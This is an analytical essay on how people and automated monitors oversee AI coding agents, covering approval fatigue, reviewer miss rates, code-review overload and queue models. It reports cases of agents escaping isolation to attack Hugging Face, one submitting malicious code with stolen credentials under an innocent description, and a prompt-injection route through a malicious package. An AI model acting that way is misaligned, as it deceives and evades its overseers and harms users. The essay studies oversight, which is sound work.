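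Anthropic conceded in August that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that the 97% approval rate suggested many users were clicking by reflex. The company had a reason to prefer this reading, since it was promoting a model that decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. It was about to make this automated reviewer the default for most individual and team customers.

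The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a user catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user rejects 30, an approval rate of 97%. If ten of the requests were harmful, he may have rejected all of them, along with 20 harmless ones he didn't want for other reasons. If 50 were harmful, he may have rejected only ten of them and the same 20 harmless ones, and so approved 40 harmful requests. The low rate at which the Crown disallowed colonial acts was ambiguous for the same reason.

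Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these cases apart:

- A specialist could grade a random sample of approved commands without knowing what the user decided, which would show how many harmful ones got through.
- Anthropic could publish rejection rates by type of command. An attentive user should reject deletions and uploads much more often than test runs.
- The time before each click would show whether users take longer over a long or unfamiliar command.
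- An experimenter could plant a dangerous request and count how many people stop it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved it.

There is some evidence that users approve harmful commands in real work. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions for harm. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the customers had agreed to let it use their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentage doesn't show how common such harm was across all sessions.

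Harmful commands do not always look alarming. One entry in Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour describes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository because it had misinterpreted an instruction. To catch the mistake, a user would probably have had to compare the command with what they had asked for, rather than read it on its own.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, which could mean that users were paying less attention or that newer models made fewer bad requests. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since the automated reviewer became available in March and some users stopped seeing most prompts. Anthropic did not explain how it counted either figure, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

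The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that users can pay attention. Users see a plan only once or a few times in a task, it is written in plain language, and they can reject it because they prefer a different design. Commands come far more often and are harder to read. But a user who has just approved a plan also has good reason to approve the commands that carry it out, just as the Board of Control had little left to change in an official draft once it had corrected the informal one.

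Standing permissions are a stronger sign that people are not reviewing individual commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. A rule that allows Python is nearly as broad as one that allows everything, because a Python script can delete files, send data to a stranger or run other commands.

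These percentages all appear to be shares of active command-line users. If so, only about 1.5% of users had written only narrower rules. The interpreter rules are looser than the invented governor's permission to grant small plots, because they hardly limit what the agent may do. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weak evidence about habits, because a user who did so once may have been working on something trivial. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts turned off, 25%, is more informative. Those sessions contributed few or no prompts to the 97%, so the people still answering prompts may have been the more careful users, or may not have found the setting.

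Some users review every command when the stakes are high. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, uses the automated reviewer for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent can change live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, had built his own filter before Anthropic released one. It approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. His figure supports the harmless explanation for a high approval rate, that most actions are routine, but it describes only one engineer's work.

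Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once. One agent he started at ten in the evening worked until five and left him three pull requests to read in the morning. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. These are a vendor's success stories, so they probably leave out less satisfied customers, but they show reviewers moving from checking commands to checking finished work. By December 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed automated review as the starting mode for terminal sessions.

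### Finished code

Reviewing finished code lets a person judge the whole change at once and ignore the many small steps behind it, but it works only if somebody has time to read the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

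| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
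| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI caused only part of the increase. He et al. compared developers only with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Reviewers still had to handle all the output, whatever its cause. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

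Reviewers did more careful work in absolute terms, although it made up a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that people approved without comment rose from about 50 to 150, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. These are rough calculations from rounded percentages, but they fit the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

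This is close to what would happen if review capacity were fixed. The reviewers did about as much visible work as before, and the additional code received only a bare approval or no human review. Colonial Office officials had also complained that rising numbers of papers made their minutes brief and sketchy.

An approval without comment is as hard to interpret as Newcastle's N. The reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. By the end, an AI system was also commenting on most pull requests, and reviewers had no reason to repeat problems it had already raised. So attention probably fell less than the number of written comments did. The 32% of pull requests that no person reviewed are clearer evidence, although the company may have chosen to skip the safest ones.

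After the target, pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The records show only elapsed time, so the delay could mean that reviewers examined the AI's code more carefully or that it waited longer while they did something else.

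The slowest cases are better evidence of a queue. Before AI use grew, nine in ten merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That figure rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive human review. He and colleagues describe this as the company routing work around the reviewers instead of reviewing faster.

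Despite all this, the usual signs of poor review did not appear. Merge rates fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests meant to undo an earlier change also declined slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers had been letting through a lot of obviously broken code, some of these measures should have changed noticeably.

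But a merge rate is weak evidence of quality when reviewers are looking less closely. Whether a change is later undone is a better test, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and slow problems, such as code that nobody understands, may take years to appear. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, though they do not claim that it held up in every respect. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may not have pushed through as much code.

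*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were also closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little previous stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for code that people wrote alone. The lighter scrutiny of newcomers' AI-assisted changes is worrying because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

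*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that when people step in, they often guide or supervise the agent instead of independently inspecting the code it submitted. A person who tells an agent to try again may have paid attention only to whether it followed the instructions.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. It held the author and month constant, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings, but it covered only one firm, whose reviewers may work differently from those elsewhere.

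By late 2026 the reviewers were using AI too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 82% had used AI to help with reviews, and 80% of those used it at least half the time. Most kept some control, with 89% checking whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. Between 13% and 23% had AI generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had more pull requests to review, though the survey could not establish this.

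### Thirty thousand agents

AI companies' agents produce far more than people could read. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how the company oversees its own agents, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main ones. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

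Spending ten seconds on each of the month's billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours. A senior Colonial Office clerk worked 1,560 hours a year, so the task would take about 1,800 people working those hours for a year. Many of the decisions must have been trivial, but a person or a system still has to find the ones that were not.

The monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. Claude Code's customers reject a far higher share of prompts, 3%, but the monitor checks every action, including harmless ones that would not prompt a user, and users also reject commands for reasons other than danger. The low block rate might mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things, and the number of blocks doesn't show which.

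A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both reports describe the same transcripts, the system read between 50 and 100 million a week, and people saw at most one in a million.

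People can properly judge 50 cases a week, but automated systems choose which 50 they see. Stephen's clerks also sorted business before it reached a minister, though the papers they marked as routine still crossed his desk with a minute attached. At Anthropic, a transcript that the systems wrongly pass over normally never reaches a person. People could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal data, and they would be well placed to try this.

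The code this activity produces also needs reviewers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. That increase is much larger than the one that doubled reviewers' load at the company He and colleagues studied, although their study counted pull requests rather than the amount of code.

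### Reading the record of the July attack

Human reading ought to be most thorough in an investigation after a serious incident, because the investigators know that something went wrong and roughly when. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a system for installing software packages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

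OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

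Reading the 63,000 or so ordinary messages for 30 seconds each, and ignoring the files, would have taken the investigators 525 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. The transcripts were much longer. If they averaged a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, about 42 years at the Colonial Office's pace. The investigators called doing a similar study by hand "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

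Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, often with teams of further agents under them, searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. The people then checked the passages and as much of the analysis as they could. This was hard, because the messages made little sense out of context and the analysis alone came to well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

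The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Another error was subtler. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the agent analysing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check the analysis, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

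Some of the human investigators' checks did not depend on reading everything. They tried to identify the senders of 100 random messages from the period, which showed that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, it supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. This exchange took weeks, far less time than London needed to get missing papers from a governor.

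The choice of reader was more awkward, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did most of the reading. Nearly all the rest had been running an unreleased OpenAI model. The Colonial Office had taken a similar risk when it asked governors to report on complaints about themselves. Unlike Eyre, a fresh copy of a model has no career to protect, but it may share the tendencies that led other copies to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident they would have.

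According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, had no strong reason to think the agents had tried to sabotage the analysis, but he doubted that this would still be true in future investigations.

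## Experiments on reviewers who see many routine requests

Logs from real work can't show how many harmful requests reviewers let through, but an experimenter can plant one and record who stops it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with people using its coding agent. Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades with X-rays of luggage, mammograms and letters on a screen.

### One dangerous command per session

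For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

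The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
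| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The testers and the automated reviewer therefore tended to miss the same commands. If each tester had acted as a second check on the automated reviewer, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the automated reviewer alone.

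Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is the study's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the dangerous commands they missed. If they had refused 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 they approved.

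Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups and doesn't show that individual testers got worse. It is good evidence of fatigue if the vendor chose at random when each tester saw the command, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The late group was also fairly small. If the refusal rate fell steadily, the group had at most about 300 testers, who stopped about 15 commands.

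The experiment's design makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The code was not the testers' own, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted it, and they may reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. This probably made them less careful than a programmer would be with his employer's database. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more careful or more anxious to finish the coding task quickly.

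The staged prompt could also have affected the result in either direction. The dangerous command had nothing to do with the work in progress, so it should have stood out more than real dangerous commands, which often look like a sensible next step. But a programmer who understands his own project may notice a wrong file name that would mean nothing to a stranger.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and it did not publish the list of commands or say how many different ones there were. It also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. If they refused harmless commands about as rarely as Claude Code's real users, who reject 3% of prompts, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. On that assumption, the testers were paying some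 attention, but much less than the prompts required.

### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic, most actions never reach the automated reviewer's model. Claude Code immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. It suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can normally inspect and undo them.

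Shell commands, requests to the internet and changes outside the project go to the model, which checks them in two passes. In the first pass it answers only yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons about it in a second pass before deciding. It applies more than twenty default rules against things like destroying data, sending it to outsiders or weakening security, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. When it blocks something, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

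The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not argue the model into a bad decision. London, by contrast, usually judged a governor's act from a dispatch in which he defended it. Leaving out the files and web pages stops hostile text in them from influencing the model, but the remaining input doesn't always show where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

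Anthropic tested the two passes in March 2026:

| Test | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass saves users many interruptions, but it lets through nearly three times as many real harmful actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to spot.

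In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also mistook earlier approval of something comparable for consent. An official who applied a precedent too readily could make the same mistake.

Anthropic acknowledged in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study with the testers compares the automated reviewer with the way people typically click through requests, so it gives little evidence of how the reviewer would compare with an attentive expert.

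The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the August results on his blog the next day. He accepted that approval fatigue is real and that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking the user for approval, but pointed out that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests, when that second package steals the user's data. He could not see how any automated reviewer would stop this, since the command looks like an ordinary part of the job. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, and preferred to run agents where they have no access to anything valuable.

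The automated reviewer let through 11% of dangerous actions, far less than the testers' 86%, but the number of accidents also depends on how many dangerous actions agents attempt. If agents that no longer stop for approval attempted eight times as many, the automated reviewer would let through about as many as the testers did. Agents probably do attempt more when they work for hours without interruption, though eight times as many would be a very large increase.

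Outsiders have tested Anthropic's automated reviewer, but Anthropic commissioned the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated reviewer on. But the average success rate against these models was only 0.09% without the reviewer, so the test could show very little about what the reviewer added.

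### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic avoided the artificial setting by comparing real sessions. Among the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded severity from 0 to 10, and there was a gap at every level Anthropic tested.

This is encouraging, but the users chose how to supervise the agent. Careful users may have kept manual approval for risky work on live systems, as Anthropic advised. The manual sessions would then have contained more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed them. A user may also have read a prompt for a drastic action, decided it was necessary and approved it. If he had not asked for the action earlier, the grading model may have counted it as unrequested harm.

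The published rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which kind of review has more harmful sessions overall. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automated ones. Those rates would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones, so the automated reviewer would have the lower rate but more harmful sessions. These totals are invented, and the real ones could just as easily favour the automated reviewer. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many sessions of each kind there were and how many its systems flagged.

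### An independent test with eighteen actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a smaller experiment without funding from an employer or institution. Each of the 113 participants, all Americans who did not work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

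One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the necessary actions and sent the participant the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The remaining participants wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | People | Average prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
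|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model filtered the actions | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the first group spent a little over two minutes on their 18 decisions, hardly long enough to tire anyone, yet they approved 40% of the actions that went too far. For the second group, the model cut the prompts from 18 to 10, 7 of which should have been refused, but these participants did no better.

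Yan counted much milder mistakes as failures than Anthropic did. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The participants were evidently reading the prompts, and some may have liked an action they had not asked for. Their own money and privacy were also not at risk.

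Surprisingly, the people who wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the first group did, after adjustment for the particular actions (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rule-writers and the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" dropped out of these later decisions, leaving the more permissive participants, and because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone after the initial random assignment.

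### Why people miss rare things

Dangerous commands are presumably rare, and psychologists have studied in detail how people search for rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known result in 2005, using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When they reduced the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the participants' miss rate rose fourfold, although the people and the kind of picture stayed the same.

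Trained people have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, too few to make cancer noticeably more common there. Later, six radiologists read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the separate session. The six knew that the session was a study, which may have made them more attentive, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

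A reviewer can miss more dangerous commands either because he has become worse at telling them from harmless ones or because he now wants stronger evidence before he refuses. Suppose he catches 84% of dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 16% of harmless ones. If he becomes more reluctant to refuse, he might catch only 50% and wrongly refuse 2%, even though his ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity and the amount of evidence he requires his criterion.

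Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there. Their sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The real shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some studies with weaker results were never published. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, but dangerous commands may be much rarer.

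The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A programmer gets similar feedback when he approves a command, it runs and nothing visibly goes wrong. But a permission prompt isn't exactly a visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted items one at a time without being told the answers and widened their idea of a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who behaved like this would grow more suspicious as dangerous commands became less common. Anthropic's testers don't seem to have done so, since they refused fewer dangerous commands later in the session.

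*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried several of the usual remedies for missing rare targets. Putting two people on the same search did not help, nor did forcing people to answer more slowly. Detection improved only with short bursts of frequent targets in which people learned whether they were right, but false alarms also rose. This fits a change of criterion, since people who become readier to object will also object to more harmless things.

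### Separating volume from boredom, expertise and trust

The rarity of dangerous requests is different from the volume of requests. A reviewer could see ten requests a day and find a dangerous one only once a year, or see a thousand a day and find ten. Most of the rare-target experiments compare different proportions of targets, so they provide little evidence about the effect of giving reviewers more requests.

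Research on vigilance comes closer. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this research to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. A review called *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a fall of 15% in half an hour on a monotonous task. However, these experiments mostly test the effect of time spent on a dull job, and people can get bored even when they have very little work to do.

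Boredom may also explain part of the effect of rarity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people in the UK search for a T among Ls on their own computers. Everybody did 1,420 searches, with the target present in 10% for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People looking for rare targets missed more of them, but in most of the analyses, rarity explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. Volume can't explain the difference, because both groups did the same number of searches. However, the participants reported their own mind wandering, and the experiment did not control it. Dewis and colleagues concluded that rarity probably still has some direct effect.

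The best evidence that volume itself matters is the "event rate effect", in which people's detection declines more over the course of a task when routine items arrive faster. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes this effect in a study of analysts who watch computer networks for attacks. A programmer whose agent produces prompts faster than he can read them is in a similar position, as was a Colonial Office clerk in a year of heavy correspondence. But a permission prompt normally waits for an answer, whereas a signal on an analyst's screen may pass, so a programmer who is willing to let the agent wait can set the rate himself.

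Expertise seems to protect people only partly. The radiologists in the earlier mammogram study were experts and still missed rare cancers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested whether experience protects radiologists from bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Fifty mammograms is a small amount of work, so trust in the suggestions had a large effect even without a high volume of cases. A minister who received each dispatch with an official's recommendation already attached was open to the same influence.

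People can also trust a machine too little. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the mammograms first and a person read them second. The second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 observations. The AI had flagged 13 of these, mostly small or subtle, and the reader dismissed the warnings. The AI had missed the other 32 too, but this is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the reader might have missed them without the AI.

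Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time sometimes can't make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and the files they work on, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do. Sending the user fewer of these prompts would not make them easier to judge.

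In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Some users do this to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Yan's participants, who faced 18 actions, chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules, while nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. The two groups differ in many other ways, and programmers may have good reasons to trust routine commands. But the contrast suggests that a large number of requests mainly leads people to stop reviewing each one, and to a lesser extent makes them worse at the reviewing they still do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not be taken for a preference.

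We can't tell from Anthropic's testers how much of the fall from 17% to 5% was due to volume. By the fiftieth prompt they had also been working longer, had probably become more bored, and had watched the agent behave well for most of the session. An experiment could separate some of these effects by giving programmers either 40 or 400 prompts over the same two hours, with either 2.5% or 10% of them dangerous. Comparing groups with the same proportion of dangerous prompts would show the effect of volume, and comparing groups with the same number of prompts would show the effect of rarity. The programmers would have to work on projects they cared about, and the experimenters would have to record how often the programmers refused harmless commands as well as dangerous ones.

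## Models of an overloaded supervisor and how well the two cases fit

An experiment that varied volume and rarity separately would show how real reviewers behave. Until somebody runs one, simple models can show how a shortage of time would affect even a supervisor who was never bored or careless.

### A queue that grows

Suppose an official can judge ten papers a day on average. Papers arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The standard formula for this kind of queue gives the average time a paper waits before he starts on it:

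wait in days = (*a* ÷ *c*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is the number of papers arriving each day and *c* is the number he can judge.

| Papers arriving each day | Share of his time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 days |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 days |
| 11 | More than he has | Grows without limit |

If 11 papers arrive each day, the backlog grows by 260 in a working year. Eventually he must refuse some papers, answer them later and later, or pass some unread. He can also spend less time on each one, which keeps the pile small and hides the shortage.

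Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs for a proper review, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. This is some of the most direct evidence that a shortage of time makes reviewers more lenient, although a promotion may change an examiner in other ways.

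The formula can't show whether the Colonial Office was overloaded unless someone first decides how long a paper deserves. By the office's own later standard, about 75 minutes a paper, the 21 clerks of 1886 had about 12% more time than they needed. If Buckner is right about the use of precedents, routine papers needed much less time, and the clerks had a good deal of time to spare.

The number of papers had risen by 3.3% a year since 1866. At that rate, with no new clerks, the 12% margin would have disappeared by about 1890. This fits the later memorandum, which reported almost every department over the standard. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled in roughly ten months, so the same margin would have lasted about seven weeks.

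Naito proves that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. Hiring only delays this. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit what enters the queue by scoring submissions on things a clerk can count, such as pages and citations.

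Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and does not apply the argument to institutions that control their own caseload. A patent office has to take whatever applicants send, but a company decides how many agents to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a company set a maximum load for each reviewer and, whenever the queue exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The Colonial Office could add clerks, with the Treasury's permission, but it couldn't pause a colony's business to shorten the queue.

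Even a stable queue can be too slow. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human answer with the time in which somebody could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the designer has to hire more operators, refer fewer actions to them, forbid the action, or treat it as refused when nobody answers in time. The wait for an answer from London included two ocean voyages. Glenelg could still reverse D'Urban's annexation after a year and a half, but by the time the directors considered the Satara case, a new raja was on the throne.

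AI assistance may not shorten the queue either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that passes tasks to an AI system and reviews the results. The average task takes less human time, but a few failures come back and take much longer, so the average wait can rise. An overloaded team recovers only if its total work falls, including the repair of missed errors. Suppose 100 tasks take ten minutes each by hand, or 1,000 minutes in total. With AI, the team spends two minutes reviewing each task and two hours repairing each error that gets through. Five such errors bring the total to 800 minutes, but eight bring it to 1,160, which is more than the work took by hand.

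### Checking a sample

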